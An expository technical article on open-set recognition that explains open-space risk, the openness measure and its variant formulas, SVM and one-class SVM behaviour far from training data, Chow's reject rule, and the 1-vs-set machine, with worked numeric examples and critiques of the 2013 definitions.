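# Open-space risk and compact abating probability in open-set recognition

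## Why an ordinary classifier labels every input

Open-set recognition is the task of classifying inputs when some of them belong to classes that were absent from training. An open-set classifier has to identify the classes it learned and reject everything else. Most work on classification assumes the easier, closed-set case, in which every test input belongs to one of the training classes and the only possible mistake is to pick the wrong one. *Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a biologist who wants to find a single species of fish. Every other object that might appear in the picture is a potential negative, and nobody can collect training examples of them all.

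Suppose the species is salmon. Salmon is then a known class, which the classifier learns to recognise and name. If the biologist also gathers pictures of trout and seaweed as examples of what to reject, trout and seaweed are known negative classes. A diver's boot that first appears after training belongs to an unknown class.

The 2013 paper proposed open-space risk as a quantity for an open-set classifier to keep small. It is roughly the share of the space far from all training data that the classifier assigns to a known class. Later work added the compact abating probability model, a class score that falls with distance from the training data. Both ideas address the geometry of ordinary classifiers, which assign every point in the feature space to a known class, however far it is from the training data.

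### The linear support vector machine

Before classification, feature extraction turns each input, such as a photograph, into a feature vector, which is a list of d numbers like pixel intensities or counts of edges in different directions. Each vector is a point in a d-dimensional feature space, and training divides that space. The positive region of a class is the set of points that receive its label.

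The support vector machine (SVM) was the standard tool for this when open-set recognition took shape. In its linear form it separates two classes with a flat boundary: a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, a hyperplane in more. It gives each point x the score

s(x) = w·x + b,

where w is a vector of weights and b is a constant, the bias term. A positive score means one class and a negative score the other. Many boundaries may separate the same training data, and the SVM picks the one with the widest gap on either side. Formally, it minimises ½‖w‖² on the condition that yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 for every training point xᵢ, with yᵢ equal to +1 for one class and −1 for the other. The gap has width 2/‖w‖, so the smallest w gives the widest gap.

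Six points are enough to see what follows. Put three dogs at (3, 3), (4, 3) and (3, 4), and three frogs at (1, 1), (0, 1) and (1, 0). The closest dog and frog are (3, 3) and (1, 1). The SVM sets its boundary halfway between them, with w = (½, ½) and b = −2, which gives

s(x) = (x₁ + x₂)/2 − 2.

The dog at (3, 3) scores 1 and the other two score 1.5. No two training points are more than 5 units apart, but an input at (100, 100) is more than 136 units from the nearest dog. The SVM gives this input a score of 98, far higher than any training dog's, and labels it a dog. Software often converts such scores to probabilities with a logistic function, in its simplest form 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The dog at (3, 3) then gets a probability of 0.73, while the distant input gets a value that differs from 1 by less than 10⁻⁴². An input far off to one side of the dogs can also score higher than they do. A point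 at (100, −90) scores 3, twice the highest training score.

The boundary divides the plane into two half-spaces, and every point in a half-space gets the same class label, however far it is from the training data. The training objective does not discourage this because it refers only to the training points. Scheirer and colleagues accept that a wide margin is a sensible way to treat the space between the classes. They object to how the rest of the space is treated, since there is often no data point on the far side from which to measure a margin.

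Changing the shape of the boundary cannot fully fix this problem in a classifier that must always name a known class. A region is bounded if it fits inside some ball of finite radius. A finite number of bounded regions cannot cover an unbounded space, so at least one class must have an unbounded region. The classifier also needs to be able to answer "none of these", and to do so for the right inputs.

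### Several classes and curved boundaries

With more than two classes, the usual method is one-vs-rest. For each known class, the designer trains a separate SVM with that class as positive and all the other training classes as negative. A new input is assigned to the class whose SVM gives the highest score. The system could reject any input that every SVM scores below zero. But with linear SVMs, each positive region is still a half-space, and the point at (100, 100) is still classified as a dog.

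Scheirer and colleagues add that these boundaries separate known classes from one another, and that examples of unknown classes can fall on either side. A single additional training example can also tilt a boundary. If the boundary turns by 5 degrees about a point near the data, it moves by about 87 units at a distance of 1,000 units, so the label that far out depends on which examples happened to be in the training sample.

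Curved boundaries come from kernels. Training and using an SVM requires only dot products between pairs of points, so the designer can replace the dot product with another function k(x, y) that acts as a dot product in some richer, implicit space. The most common choice is the Gaussian or radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which Schölkopf, Williamson and colleagues (2000), in *Support Vector Method for Novelty Detection*, write as

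k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/c).

The kernel equals 1 when the two points coincide and falls toward 0 as they separate, and the width c controls how quickly it falls. With c = 1, the kernel value is 0.37 for two points one unit apart and about 0.0001 for two points three units apart. The score of a two-class SVM becomes a weighted sum of these values plus the bias term, with positive weights on training examples of one class and negative weights on those of the other. Only the support vectors, which lie on the edge of the gap or on the wrong side of it, have non-zero weight.

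An RBF kernel changes the classifier's behaviour far from the data. At (100, 100), every kernel value is practically zero, and so is their sum, so the label depends only on the sign of b. An RBF kernel therefore allows a bounded positive region but does not guarantee one.

### The one-class SVM

One older method does reject distant points. The one-class SVM of Schölkopf and colleagues trains on examples of a single class, with no negatives, and looks for a small region that holds most of them. Let Φ(x) stand for the image of x in the kernel's implicit space. The method separates the images of the training points from the origin of that space, as if the origin were the only member of a second class. For ℓ training points it minimises

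½‖w‖² + (1/(νℓ)) Σ ξᵢ − ρ,

on the condition that w·Φ(xᵢ) ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every i. The offset ρ is the score that a point must reach for the classifier to accept it. Each slack ξᵢ measures how far training point i falls short of ρ, and the parameter ν, between 0 and 1, fixes the price of falling short. With the Gaussian kernel a solution always exists that puts every training point on the far side from the origin, because all the images have length 1 and positive dot products with each other.

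The trained classifier accepts x when Σ αᵢ k(xᵢ, x) ≥ ρ. The weights αᵢ are non-negative and add up to 1, and none may exceed 1/(νℓ). A training point left outside the region, an outlier, has the maximum weight. With 100 training points and ν = 0.1, the maximum is 0.1, so there can be at most ten outliers, because more would push the sum above 1. At least ten points must be support vectors, meaning points with non-zero weight, because fewer could not bring the sum up to 1. In general, the share of training points that are outliers is never more than ν, and the share that are support vectors is never less. Under mild conditions both shares approach ν as the training set grows.

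On a toy problem with a few stray points in one corner, Schölkopf and colleagues set ν to 0.5 and found that 47% of the training points fell outside the region and 59% were support vectors. At ν = 0.1 the figures were 3% and 24%, and the method had to take the stray points into account. Keeping ν at 0.5 and shrinking the kernel width c from 0.5 to 0.1 had the same effect on the stray points. They then ran the method on handwritten digits, adding the class labels to the inputs, and most of the 20 worst outliers were odd-looking or mislabelled. This result is useful, but it concerns strange members of the known classes. The parameter ν controls how much of the training data the classifier leaves outside the region and provides no guarantee about unknown classes.

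With a Gaussian kernel and a positive offset ρ, the one-class SVM rejects (100, 100) because the kernel sum there is nearly zero, which is below ρ. With a linear kernel, the region it accepts is again a half-space. Computer-vision researchers made only modest use of the method. Scheirer and colleagues attribute this partly to closed-set testing, which gives no credit for rejecting unknowns, and partly to the method's weaknesses. With Gaussian kernels it tended to overfit, fitting the region so tightly to the training points that it rejected new members of the class, and users chose the kernel width by rules of thumb. It also ignores the information in the known negatives.

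### Rejecting the uncertain

The idea that a classifier may decline to answer is much older. C. K. Chow proposed an optimal rule for it in 1957, while working on machines that read printed characters at the Burroughs Corporation, and analysed the rule further in 1970. Agrawala (1977), in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, reprints both papers. Chow starts from the posterior probability of each class, the probability that the input belongs to class i given the observed vector v:

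P(i | v) = pᵢF(v | i) / Σⱼ pⱼF(v | j).

Here pᵢ is how often class i occurs and F(v | i) is the probability density of v given class i. The machine finds the class with the largest posterior, accepts it if that posterior is at least 1 − t, and otherwise rejects the input. The threshold t is the loss from a rejection divided by the loss from an error, when a correct answer has zero loss. If an error is ten times as bad as sending a cheque to a clerk, then t = 0.1 and the machine answers only when the largest posterior is at least 0.9. Chow proved that no other rule achieves a lower error rate at the same rejection rate.

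The proof assumes that the class frequencies and densities are given and that every input is one of the listed characters. Chow begins by removing from the space any region where all the known classes have zero density. Only an unknown input could fall in such a region.

One of Chow's own examples shows the consequence. Two equally frequent classes produce a single measurement v, normally distributed with means μ₁ > μ₂ and the same standard deviation σ. The rule then rejects v only when

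|v − (μ₁ + μ₂)/2| < (σ²/(μ₁ − μ₂)) · ln(1/t − 1),

which is a strip around the midpoint. With means of 4 and 0, σ = 1 and t = 0.1, the strip runs from about 1.45 to 2.55. Consider an input at v = 100. It lies 96 standard deviations above the nearer mean, and that class produces such a value with a density below 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰. The other class is less likely still to produce it, by a factor of about 10¹⁷⁰. Since the posterior depends only on the ratio of the two densities, it comes out as practically 1 and the machine accepts. If v really had to come from one of the two classes, this would be the correct answer.

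Chow's rule therefore rejects an input that could plausibly belong to either of two known classes, but accepts an unknown input that lies far from both. Dalitz (2009), in *Reject Options and Confidence Measures for kNN Classifiers*, traces the terms for this distinction to Dubuisson and Masson. In 1993 they named Chow's kind of rejection an ambiguity reject and added a distance reject, for inputs too far from all training data to belong to any training class. An ambiguity rule may also reject some unknown inputs, but Dalitz considers this a random side effect.

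The dogs and frogs example shows how much the two criteria can differ. A nearest-neighbour classifier estimates the posterior of a class as its share among the k training points closest to the input. For (100, 100) and k = 3, all three neighbours are dogs, so the estimated posterior for dog is 3/3, or complete certainty. But the average distance to those neighbours is about 137, while no two training dogs are more than 1.5 units apart, so any sensible limit on distance would reject the point.

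Dalitz objects to adding "unknown" as one more class in an otherwise unchanged classifier, because the distribution of that class is itself unknown and can't be estimated from the training data. Examples of known negatives help a classifier reject those negatives and perhaps similar inputs. The rule for rejecting unknowns therefore needs a different basis from the rule for choosing between known classes.

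### Face recognition before 2013

Face recognition researchers had meanwhile been running open-set tests for years, because cameras in real use also photograph people who aren't in the system. *Face Recognition Vendor Test 2002 Performance Metrics* (Grother, Micheals and Phillips, 2003) described the procedure for a large evaluation of commercial systems, and *Evaluation Methods in Face Recognition* (Phillips, Grother and Micheals, 2011) restated it. The system holds a gallery, which contains one stored sample of each person it should recognize. The testers present two sets of new images, one of people in the gallery and one of people outside it. The system scores each new image's similarity to every sample in the gallery and raises an alarm only if the best score reaches an operating threshold τ.

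The detection and identification rate is the fraction of gallery members whose correct match ranks first and scores at least τ. The false alarm rate is the fraction of strangers whose best score is at least τ. Raising the threshold τ lowers both rates, so testers report the trade-off as a curve. Closed-set identification is the special case where τ is minus infinity and the test leaves out strangers, because every stranger would set off a false alarm. In 2005, Li and Wechsler likewise described open-set face recognition as the case in which some of the people presented have no match in the gallery, so the system needs a reject option.

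This is a sound way to measure how a finished system handles a given sample of inputs from unknown classes, but it doesn't show how to build such a system. If the score comes from the linear SVM of the dogs and frogs, no value of τ that accepts even one training dog will reject the point at (100, 100), because that point scores higher than every training dog. A threshold can separate distant inputs from known ones only if scores fall as inputs move away from the training data, and the test procedure doesn't require that. Scheirer and colleagues knew of no formal definition of open-set recognition outside such evaluation protocols, and they set out to supply one that penalizes a classifier for labeling space far from its training data.

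## The 2013 definitions of open-space risk and openness

Scheirer and colleagues start their definition from standard learning theory, in which training minimizes some measure of expected error. They treat recognition one class at a time. Each class has a label y, and a joint probability P(x, y) describes how often feature vectors x and classes occur together. The class of interest, say salmon, has the label 1. A recognition function f returns 1 where it accepts an input as salmon and 0 elsewhere. Ideally, it would accept exactly the points where salmon is the most probable class.

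### The ideal risk and why nobody can compute it

A loss function L(x, y, f(x)) sets the penalty for each mistake and is zero for a correct answer. The ideal risk is the average penalty over everything the classifier might meet:

ideal risk = ∫ L(x, y, f(x)) dP(x, y).

If every mistake has a loss of 1, this average is the probability that the classifier gets a new input wrong. Computing it requires knowing P for every class, including classes for which nobody has collected data. Designers usually replace P with the training sample, giving each of the n training examples weight 1/n and everything else weight zero. The average then becomes the empirical risk. Many functions fit a finite sample equally well, so designers add an assumption, typically that f varies smoothly.

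An unknown class has no training examples, so it contributes nothing to the empirical risk. A classifier that would label the diver's boot as salmon can therefore have the same empirical risk as one that would reject it. In a 1998 thesis quoted in the 2013 paper, A. Smola calls the switch to the sample "the only way out". Scheirer and colleagues disagree because the designer also knows where the positive training examples lie, and that there is no good basis for assigning the label far from them. They call the space far from known data "open space".

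The definition of open space uses distance from the training data, because defining it as everything outside the true region of the class would require solving the recognition problem first. If an oracle marked the places where no known class occurs, a designer could build a weak recogniser without training examples by accepting everything the oracle left unmarked.

### A ratio of volumes

The 2013 paper applies John Maynard Keynes's 1921 form of the Principle of Indifference to open space. Under this principle, alternatives have equal probability if there is no known reason to prefer one to another. Every label, known or unknown, is then equally likely at every point of open space. No region of it is a better place to accept inputs than any other, so the penalty should depend only on how much open space the classifier accepts.

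An infinite space cannot carry a uniform probability, because any constant density above zero adds up to infinity. Scheirer and colleagues therefore take a large ball S that contains both the positive training examples and the positively labelled open space O, and they measure by volume inside it. The open-space risk of f is

Rₒ(f) = ∫ₒ f(x) dx / ∫ₛ f(x) dx.

Since f is either 0 or 1, the top integral is the volume of open space that the classifier accepts, and the bottom integral is all the volume it accepts within the ball. A classifier that accepts 4 units of volume, 3 of them in open space, has an open-space risk of 3/4.

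The appeal to the principle of indifference is the weakest step. The 2013 paper cites Shackel's *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference* (2007) for the idea of making probability proportional to volume, but Shackel's paper attacks the principle. Joseph Bertrand asked in 1888 how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of the inscribed equilateral triangle. The answer is 1/3, 1/2 or 1/4, depending on whether one spreads the probability evenly over the chord's direction from a fixed endpoint, its distance from the centre or the position of its midpoint. Shackel argues that nobody can apply the principle to a continuum without first supplying a measure, and concludes that the paradox still refutes the principle in its general form.

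Open-space risk has the same problem, because it depends on the choice of features as well as on the classifier. Suppose a classifier uses a single feature, the length of the fish, and accepts lengths from 0 to 4, where everything above 2 counts as open space. Its risk is 2/4, or one half. If the designer records the square of the length instead, the same classifier accepts values from 0 to 16, those above 4 are open space, and the risk is 12/16, or three quarters, even though every fish still gets the same label. Changing the unit from centimetres to inches would not change the risk, because it scales all lengths equally, but squaring stretches longer lengths more.

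This is less serious than it could be, because the 2013 paper offers the ratio as only one theoretical possibility. The ratio includes no loss function, class frequencies or class densities, and adding them would require more assumptions about classes the designer knows nothing about. Geng, Huang and Chen (2018), in *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition*, call it a qualitative description for much the same reason. A designer can also defend a penalty on volume as a sensible precaution, without claiming that unknown inputs are spread evenly through the ball. Because they may not be, the ratio is not an error rate.

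### The half-space and the effect of dimension

For the linear SVM the ratio has a simple form. Scheirer and colleagues draw a ball of radius r₁ around the training data and a much larger ball of radius r₂ with the same centre, and count the shell between them as open space. If the SVM's boundary passes through the centre, the classifier accepts half of each ball. The volume of half a ball in d dimensions is proportional to the radius to the power d, so

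Rₒ = 1 − (r₁/r₂)ᵈ.

The dogs and frogs fit this exactly, because their boundary passes through (2, 2), the centre of a circle of radius √5 (about 2.24) that holds all six training examples. The risk is 1 − 1/100 = 0.99 with an outer circle ten times as wide, and 0.9997 with one wide enough to reach the input at (100, 100). If the boundary misses the centre, the subtracted term can at most double, so the risk of a half-space still approaches 1 as the outer ball grows.

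In two dimensions it takes a fairly large outer ball to get there. But the 2013 object experiments described each image by a histogram of oriented gradients, a summary of the edge directions in different parts of the picture, which has 3,780 numbers. The exponent then matters far more than the radii:

| Dimensions d | Risk when r₂ is 1% larger than r₁ | Excess of r₂ over r₁ at which the risk reaches ½ |
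|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 | 41% |
| 10 | 0.09 | 7.2% |
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.7% |
| 3,780 | 1 − 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.018% |

Ordinary double-precision arithmetic rounds the last of these risks to exactly 1.

The ratio is this close to 1 because of the high dimension, not because the classifier is a linear SVM. In high dimensions nearly all the volume of a ball lies in a thin layer under its surface. A classifier that accepted a complete ball of radius 1.01r₁, and nothing outside it, would therefore get the same value of 1 − 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. That classifier rejects everything beyond a short distance from the data, while the SVM's half-space is unbounded. So in 3,780 dimensions the ratio for one fixed outer ball gives almost no information about how far a positive region extends. The ratios of the two classifiers differ only in how they change as the outer ball grows.

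### Three denominators and the meaning of bounded risk

Because the 2013 ratio divides by all the accepted volume, it can never exceed 1. Every classifier, even a half-space, therefore has "bounded" open-space risk in that sense, and a bound of 1 excludes no classifier. The formula gives a useful distinction only if the outer ball grows without limit. The ratio for a half-space then tends to 1. For a bounded positive region, the ratio stops changing once the ball contains the whole region, and it stays below 1 as long as the region includes some volume near the data.

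In *Learning and the Unknown* (2019), Boult, Cruz and colleagues changed the denominator, dividing the accepted volume of open space by the accepted volume near the training data. If Rₒ is the 2013 ratio for the same volumes, the new ratio is Rₒ/(1 − Rₒ), which can be infinite. Requiring a finite bound therefore excludes some algorithms, and Boult and colleagues make it the minimum requirement for a formal open-set algorithm.

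Descriptions of the ratio in words sometimes suggest yet another denominator. Barcina-Blanco, Lobo and colleagues (2023), in *Managing the unknown*, print the 2013 formula but describe it as accepted open space relative to the total measure space, which would be the volume of the whole ball whether the classifier accepts it or not. Scheirer and colleagues use this comparison themselves when they argue that the slab accepted by their 1-vs-set machine has negligible risk. The choice changes the answer considerably:

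| Positive region, as the outer ball grows | Divided by all accepted volume (2013 formula) | Divided by the whole ball | Divided by accepted volume near the data (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit near the data, 3 in open space | 0.75 | tends to 0 | 3 |
| Half-space | tends to 1 | tends to ½ | infinite |
| Nothing accepted | 0/0 | 0 | 0/0 |

A finite value in the last column is a weak requirement. The ball of radius 1.01r₁ in 3,780 dimensions meets it with a ratio of about 2 × 10¹⁶. A region with finite volume can also be unbounded, since a spike can extend to infinity if it narrows fast enough. Every bounded region has finite volume, so any classifier whose positive region is bounded and covers some volume near the data meets the 2019 minimum.

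Both published ratios are 0/0 for a classifier that rejects every input. The natural convention is to set its open-space risk to zero, since it accepts no open space. It would then be a perfect open-set classifier if open-space risk were the only criterion.

### Minimising open-set risk

The 2013 definition therefore adds the empirical risk back in. Let the training data consist of m positive examples of the class of interest and n examples of other known classes, which serve as negatives. Open-set recognition is the problem of finding the function f, within some permitted family H, that minimises the open-set risk

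Rₒ(f) + λRₑ(f).

Here Rₑ is the empirical risk on all m + n training examples, and the weight λ sets how much training errors count relative to open-space risk. Scheirer and colleagues allow various measures of training error but prefer 1/F, where F is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of accepted inputs that belong to the class, and recall is the share of the class's members that the classifier accepts. A classifier that rejects everything has a recall of zero, so F is zero and 1/F is infinite, which rules that classifier out.

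Two invented classifiers show how the weight λ affects which one is preferred. The wide one has an open-space risk of 0.9 and an F of 0.9, and the tight one has an open-space risk of 0.3 and an F of 0.6. Each classifier's total is its open-space risk plus λ/F, and the lower total is better. With λ = 1, the value used in the 2013 experiments, the wide classifier totals 2.01 and the tight one 1.97, so the tight one is preferred. With λ = 2, the totals are 3.12 and 3.63, so the wide one is preferred. The definition doesn't determine the right λ, which depends on how many unknown inputs will turn up and how much harm each kind of error does.

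Training error does not rule out every useless classifier, because the formula on its own doesn't measure generalisation to new members of the class. A classifier that accepts only a tiny ball around each positive training example accepts no open space. Unless a negative example coincides with a positive one, it also makes no training errors, so it achieves the lowest possible open-set risk. Yet it would reject almost every new salmon. Only the choice of H can exclude such a classifier. A family of flat boundaries, for instance, does not contain it.

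The opposite problem arises in high dimensions. If every classifier under consideration reaches even slightly into open space, their open-space risks may all be so close to 1 that the first term cannot distinguish them, and the minimisation then depends only on training error. Scheirer and colleagues also concede that the ratio may be intractable to compute for a given f. For their own linear machine, they replace it with a penalty based on the distance between two planes.

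The designer can add hard limits on training error by requiring the classifier to accept at least a fraction α of the positive training examples and at most a fraction β of the negatives. A face verification system, for example, might need a cap on false acceptances regardless of the effect on the rest of the objective. Some pairs of α and β have no solution, so the 2013 paper suggests fixing one and letting the optimisation handle the other. Its experiments set α = 0 and β = 1, which switches both limits off. The limits apply only to training data, so a cap of 1% on known negatives does not guarantee the same cap on unknown classes.

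### Openness

The definition has one more condition, which concerns testing. Some test inputs must come from unknown classes. In practice, experimenters take classes for which they do have labelled examples and hold them out. To state how far a test departs from the closed-set case, Scheirer and colleagues introduced a number they call openness:

openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes / (testing classes + target classes)).

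The target classes are those that the system must identify. If a system trains on 12 classes, is tested on the same 12 and must identify all of them, the fraction is 24/24 and openness is zero. More testing or target classes raise openness, and more training classes lower it. The square root slows the rise. Without it, openness would approach 1 at quite moderate numbers of classes.

Openness describes a test, so adding a hundred unknown classes to the test changes openness but not open-space risk. Open-space risk describes a trained classifier, and replacing a linear SVM with a one-class SVM changes it without changing openness.

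The face experiment in the 2013 paper used Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of photographs of public figures, and took as known classes the 12 people with at least 50 images each. The open-set tests included between 30 and 94 people, counting those 12. With 30 people the openness is 1 − √(24/42), or 24%, and with 94 it is 1 − √(24/106), or 52%. *C2AE* (2019) later extended the same set-up to 5,705 unknown people, about 70 times the 82 in the largest 2013 test, which raises openness by only 41 percentage points, to 93%.

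The object experiment is harder to reconstruct. It had 88 classes, and each classifier learned to recognise one of them, with examples from between 3 and 30 others as known negatives. The paper gives the openness as 82% with 3 negative classes and 42% with 30. Those figures come out only if all 88 classes count as targets, because each took its turn as the positive class, and if only the negatives count as training classes. An individual classifier had a single target, and its positive class was surely part of its training. Other ways of counting give quite different values for the same experiment:

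| Counting rule (88 testing classes throughout) | 3 negative classes | 30 negative classes |
|---|---|---|
| 88 targets; only negatives count as training classes | 82% | 42% |
| 1 target; only negatives count as training classes | 74% | 18% |
| 1 target; the positive class counts as well | 70% | 17% |

None of this affects the order of the tests within the experiment, but it makes comparisons of openness between papers unreliable unless the papers count classes the same way.

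### Variant formulas

Counting a single target also exposes a flaw in the formula. Suppose one of the 88-class classifiers trained on examples of all 88 classes. Nothing in the test would be unknown, yet the openness would be 1 − √(176/89), or −41%. Geng and colleagues make the same objection with 3 target classes, 10 training classes and 15 testing classes, which give −5% even though 5 of the testing classes are new. They argue that openness should depend only on what the classifier saw in training and what it meets in testing, and they replace the number of targets with the number of training classes:

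openness* = 1 − √(2 × training classes / (training classes + testing classes)).

Their example then has an openness of 11%. The two formulas agree whenever the system has to identify every class it trained on, as in the face experiment. Geng and colleagues note that most work assumes this. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) also defines openness using only the training and testing classes.

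Other papers define openness differently. *Toward an Efficient Multi-class Classification in an Open Universe* (2015) uses the plain share of labels that are missing from training. *Open-world machine learning* (2024) keeps the square root but uses the number of unknown classes where Geng and colleagues use the number of all testing classes. *Informed Mixing* (2025) does the same and also omits the "1 −", so its value falls as unknown classes are added. The last two versions look like copying errors. Two common benchmark splits show how much the versions differ. One trains on 6 of the 10 classes in a small image collection such as CIFAR10 and tests on all 10, and the other trains on 20 of the 200 classes in TinyImageNet and tests on all 200.

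| Formula | 6 known, 4 unknown | 20 known, 180 unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Scheirer and colleagues, Geng and colleagues | 13% | 57% |
| *Toward an Efficient Multi-class Classification in an Open Universe* | 40% | 90% |
| *Open-world machine learning* | −10% | 55% |
| *Informed Mixing* | 110% | 45% |

### What openness leaves out

All of these formulas use only counts of classes. Scheirer and colleagues deliberately left out the number of training examples because they think it relates to the classifier's accuracy and is not a property of the problem. The formulas also give a class with one test image the same weight as a class with fifty, which matters when people read openness as the likelihood of meeting an unknown input. *C2AE* explicitly reads it this way and sets the prior probability of an unknown to half the openness, although many people in its face dataset have only one photograph.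 No one can calculate openness for a system in real use, because the number of classes it will meet is unknown. In the 2013 paper, Scheirer and colleagues expect openness to approach 100% in almost any unconstrained setting.

The most serious omission from the openness measure is how closely the unknown classes resemble the known ones. A boot should be easier for a salmon classifier to reject than a trout when neither class was in its training data, but each adds one class to the count. *Class Anchor Clustering* (2020) reports the openness of its benchmarks but warns that visual similarity also affects their difficulty.

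Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, measured how much performance differs between unknown classes that are close to the training classes and ones that are distant, at the same openness. They took networks trained on the 1,000 standard classes of ImageNet, a large image database, and chose two sets of 1,000 unknown classes from the rest of it. ImageNet arranges its classes in a tree of meanings, from "animal" down to "elephant". They summed each candidate class's distances in the tree to all the training classes, then made an "Easy" set from distant classes and a "Hard" set from close ones. Openness is 18% for both. They scored each method by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the chance that the method rates a random image of a known class as more familiar than a random image of an unknown class. A simple method that uses the network's highest raw class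 score got 78.7% on the Easy set and 72.8% on the Hard. A specialised open-set method got 79.3% and 74.0%.

They then chose the unknown classes at random and varied how many there were. Going from 1,000 unknown classes to 10,000 raises openness from 18% to 59%, but it lowered the AUROC by only about 0.6 percentage points, roughly a tenth of the effect of similarity. The drop is small partly because AUROC compares a typical known image with a typical unknown one, so adding unknown classes of the same general kind should hardly change it. The total number of false acceptances would rise if the extra classes added images to the test set. Still, openness was a poor guide to difficulty as measured by AUROC, the field's usual metric.

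Openness can even be higher for the easier of two tests. Using a set of car photographs, Vaze and colleagues trained on 98 car models and sorted the other 98 into 76 Easy and 22 Hard classes, according to how many labelled attributes they share with the training models. The 2013 formula gives the Easy test an openness of 15% and the Hard test 5%. Both methods nevertheless scored about 10 points lower on the Hard test, on a measure that combines naming known cars correctly with rejecting unknown ones.

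Open-space risk can also miss errors on unknowns that resemble known classes. An unknown car that closely resembles a known one may lie near the training data in feature space, where accepting it adds nothing to the volume of accepted open space. *Open-world machine learning* calls semantic similarity a more rational measure of difficulty than openness, but notes that most work still relies on openness. Some newer papers, such as *SphOR* (2025), report results separately for Easy and Hard unknowns.

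## The 1-vs-set machine

Scheirer and colleagues built a classifier on their definition by adding a second plane to a linear SVM, parallel to its decision boundary. This shrinks the positive region from a half-space to the slab between the two planes. The SVM for the dogs and frogs accepts every input that scores above 0, although the dogs score only 1 to 1.5. A second plane at a score slightly above 1.5 would reject the input at (100, 100), which scores 98.

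### Placing the two planes

The base SVM can be binary, trained on the class of interest against the known negatives, or one-class, trained on the positive examples alone. The algorithm then scores every training example, positive or negative, and sorts the scores. After that it works only with these scores, because each plane parallel to the SVM's boundary corresponds to a single score. The near and far planes set the lowest and highest scores that the machine accepts.

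Scheirer and colleagues judge a slab by its width. If W is the width of the slab and W₊ is the width that just contains all the positive examples, the open-space risk of the slab is

W/W₊ + W₊/W + p₁ω₁ + p₂ω₂.

The first term is the overgeneralisation risk, which grows as the slab widens, and the second is the overspecialisation risk, which grows as it narrows. These two terms add up to 2.5 for a slab twice or half as wide as the data, and to their minimum of 2 for a slab that just fits. The remaining terms weight the open space next to the near plane (ω₁) and the far plane (ω₂) by p₁ and p₂, which the user chooses and the paper calls pressures. The paper gives no formula for ω₁ and ω₂, and it applies the pressures in a separate step after the main search.

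The search is greedy. It begins with a slab that just contains the positive examples and moves each plane along the sorted scores, looking for the lowest open-set risk. With λ = 1 and 1/F as the empirical risk, and with the pressure terms left out, the total is

W/W₊ + W₊/W + 1/F.

Suppose a one-class SVM gives five positive examples the scores 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Five known negatives, which the SVM did not see in training, score −2, −1, 4.2, 4.5 and 4.8. The first slab runs from 1 to 5 and accepts three negatives. Keeping the near plane at 1 and moving the far plane inward gives these totals:

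| Far plane | Negatives accepted | Positives rejected | Width terms | 1/F | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 0 | 2.00 | 1.30 | 3.30 |
| 4.8 | 3 | 1 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 3.50 |
| 4.5 | 2 | 1 | 2.02 | 1.38 | 3.39 |
| 4.2 | 1 | 1 | 2.05 | 1.25 | 3.30 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 2.08 | 1.13 | 3.21 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 2.50 | 1.33 | 3.83 |

The best far plane is at 4, which excludes three negatives but also one positive example. A search that started at 5 and stopped as soon as the total rose would stay at 5, because the total rises before it falls.

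The same thing happens with any slab that just fits the positive examples. Moving a plane one step inward always excludes a positive example, moving it one step outward always includes a negative one, and either step moves the width away from its optimum. Scheirer and colleagues expect the planes to move outward when all the negatives lie outside the first slab, but the two width terms can't cause this because their sum is already at its minimum. Any movement must come from a search that checks several scores ahead, from the pressures, or from a different starting point. The printed algorithm does start the near plane at the SVM's margin plane, which may leave some positive examples outside.

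### The near and far pressures

The search leaves each plane exactly on a training score, and the refinement step then shifts it by an amount that the pressures control. Scheirer and colleagues reason that unknown inputs are most likely to lie close to the near plane, while new members of the class may score slightly beyond the far one. They usually got better results when they moved the near plane closer to the class than the ordinary SVM margin and moved the far plane outward from its position after the search.

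The printed formulas are hard to follow here. If another training score lies beyond the plane, the formula combines the two scores with weights that add up to zero, so it gives a distance to move rather than a position. For the far plane, its sign is also the opposite of what the text describes, since a higher pressure would pull the plane inward.

The rule is clear when no training score lies beyond the far plane, which the paper calls relatively common. The plane then moves outward by the far pressure times W₊. The experiments used a far pressure of 4, and W₊ is 0.5 for the dogs, so the far plane moves from 1.5 to 3.5. If the near plane stays at 1, the slab is five times as wide as the class, and the distant point at (100, −90), which scores 3, is again classified as a dog. The width terms for this slab total 5.2, compared with 2 for the slab that the search chose, so the refinement can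 undo much of what the search was meant to achieve.

A new input gets the positive label if its score lies between the two planes. Prediction therefore takes almost no more computation than with a linear SVM.

### Experiments on objects and faces

The object experiments used Caltech 256, a collection of photographs in 256 categories, for all the training images and the positive test images, and ImageNet for the negative test images. Scheirer and colleagues chose 88 classes at random for one set of tests and 212 for a harder one. They went through all the classes five times, using each in turn as the positive class.

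| | 88 classes | 212 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Positive training images | 70 | 30 |
| Negative training images | 14 from each of 5 classes | 5 from each of 6 classes |
| Positive test images | 30 | 30 |
| Negative test images | 435 | 6,330 |

"Toward Open Set Recognition" compares classifiers by F-measure, the same F as in the empirical risk, because accuracy rewards rejection too much when negatives are so common. A classifier that finds one of 100 positives and rejects all 100,000 negatives is 99.9% accurate, but its F-measure is 0.02.

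Paired t-tests compared the machines' F-measures across classes for two kinds of image features. The one-class and binary 1-vs-set machines were significantly better than the SVMs with linear kernels at the 5% level in all but one comparison. The binary version also beat the SVMs with RBF kernels in all but one. It beat the linear SVM on all 25 classes plotted from the 88-class test, but these were the 25 classes on which the binary version did best. The one-class version had a higher F-measure than the binary version on 27 of the 88 classes.

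In the test with 3 to 30 negative training classes, all three binary classifiers got worse as openness rose. At 82% openness, the 1-vs-set machine made 8,129 fewer false positives than the linear SVM and 10,377 fewer than the RBF SVM. If this test also made five passes through the classes, there were 191,400 negative decisions, and the reductions were about 4% and 5% of that total.

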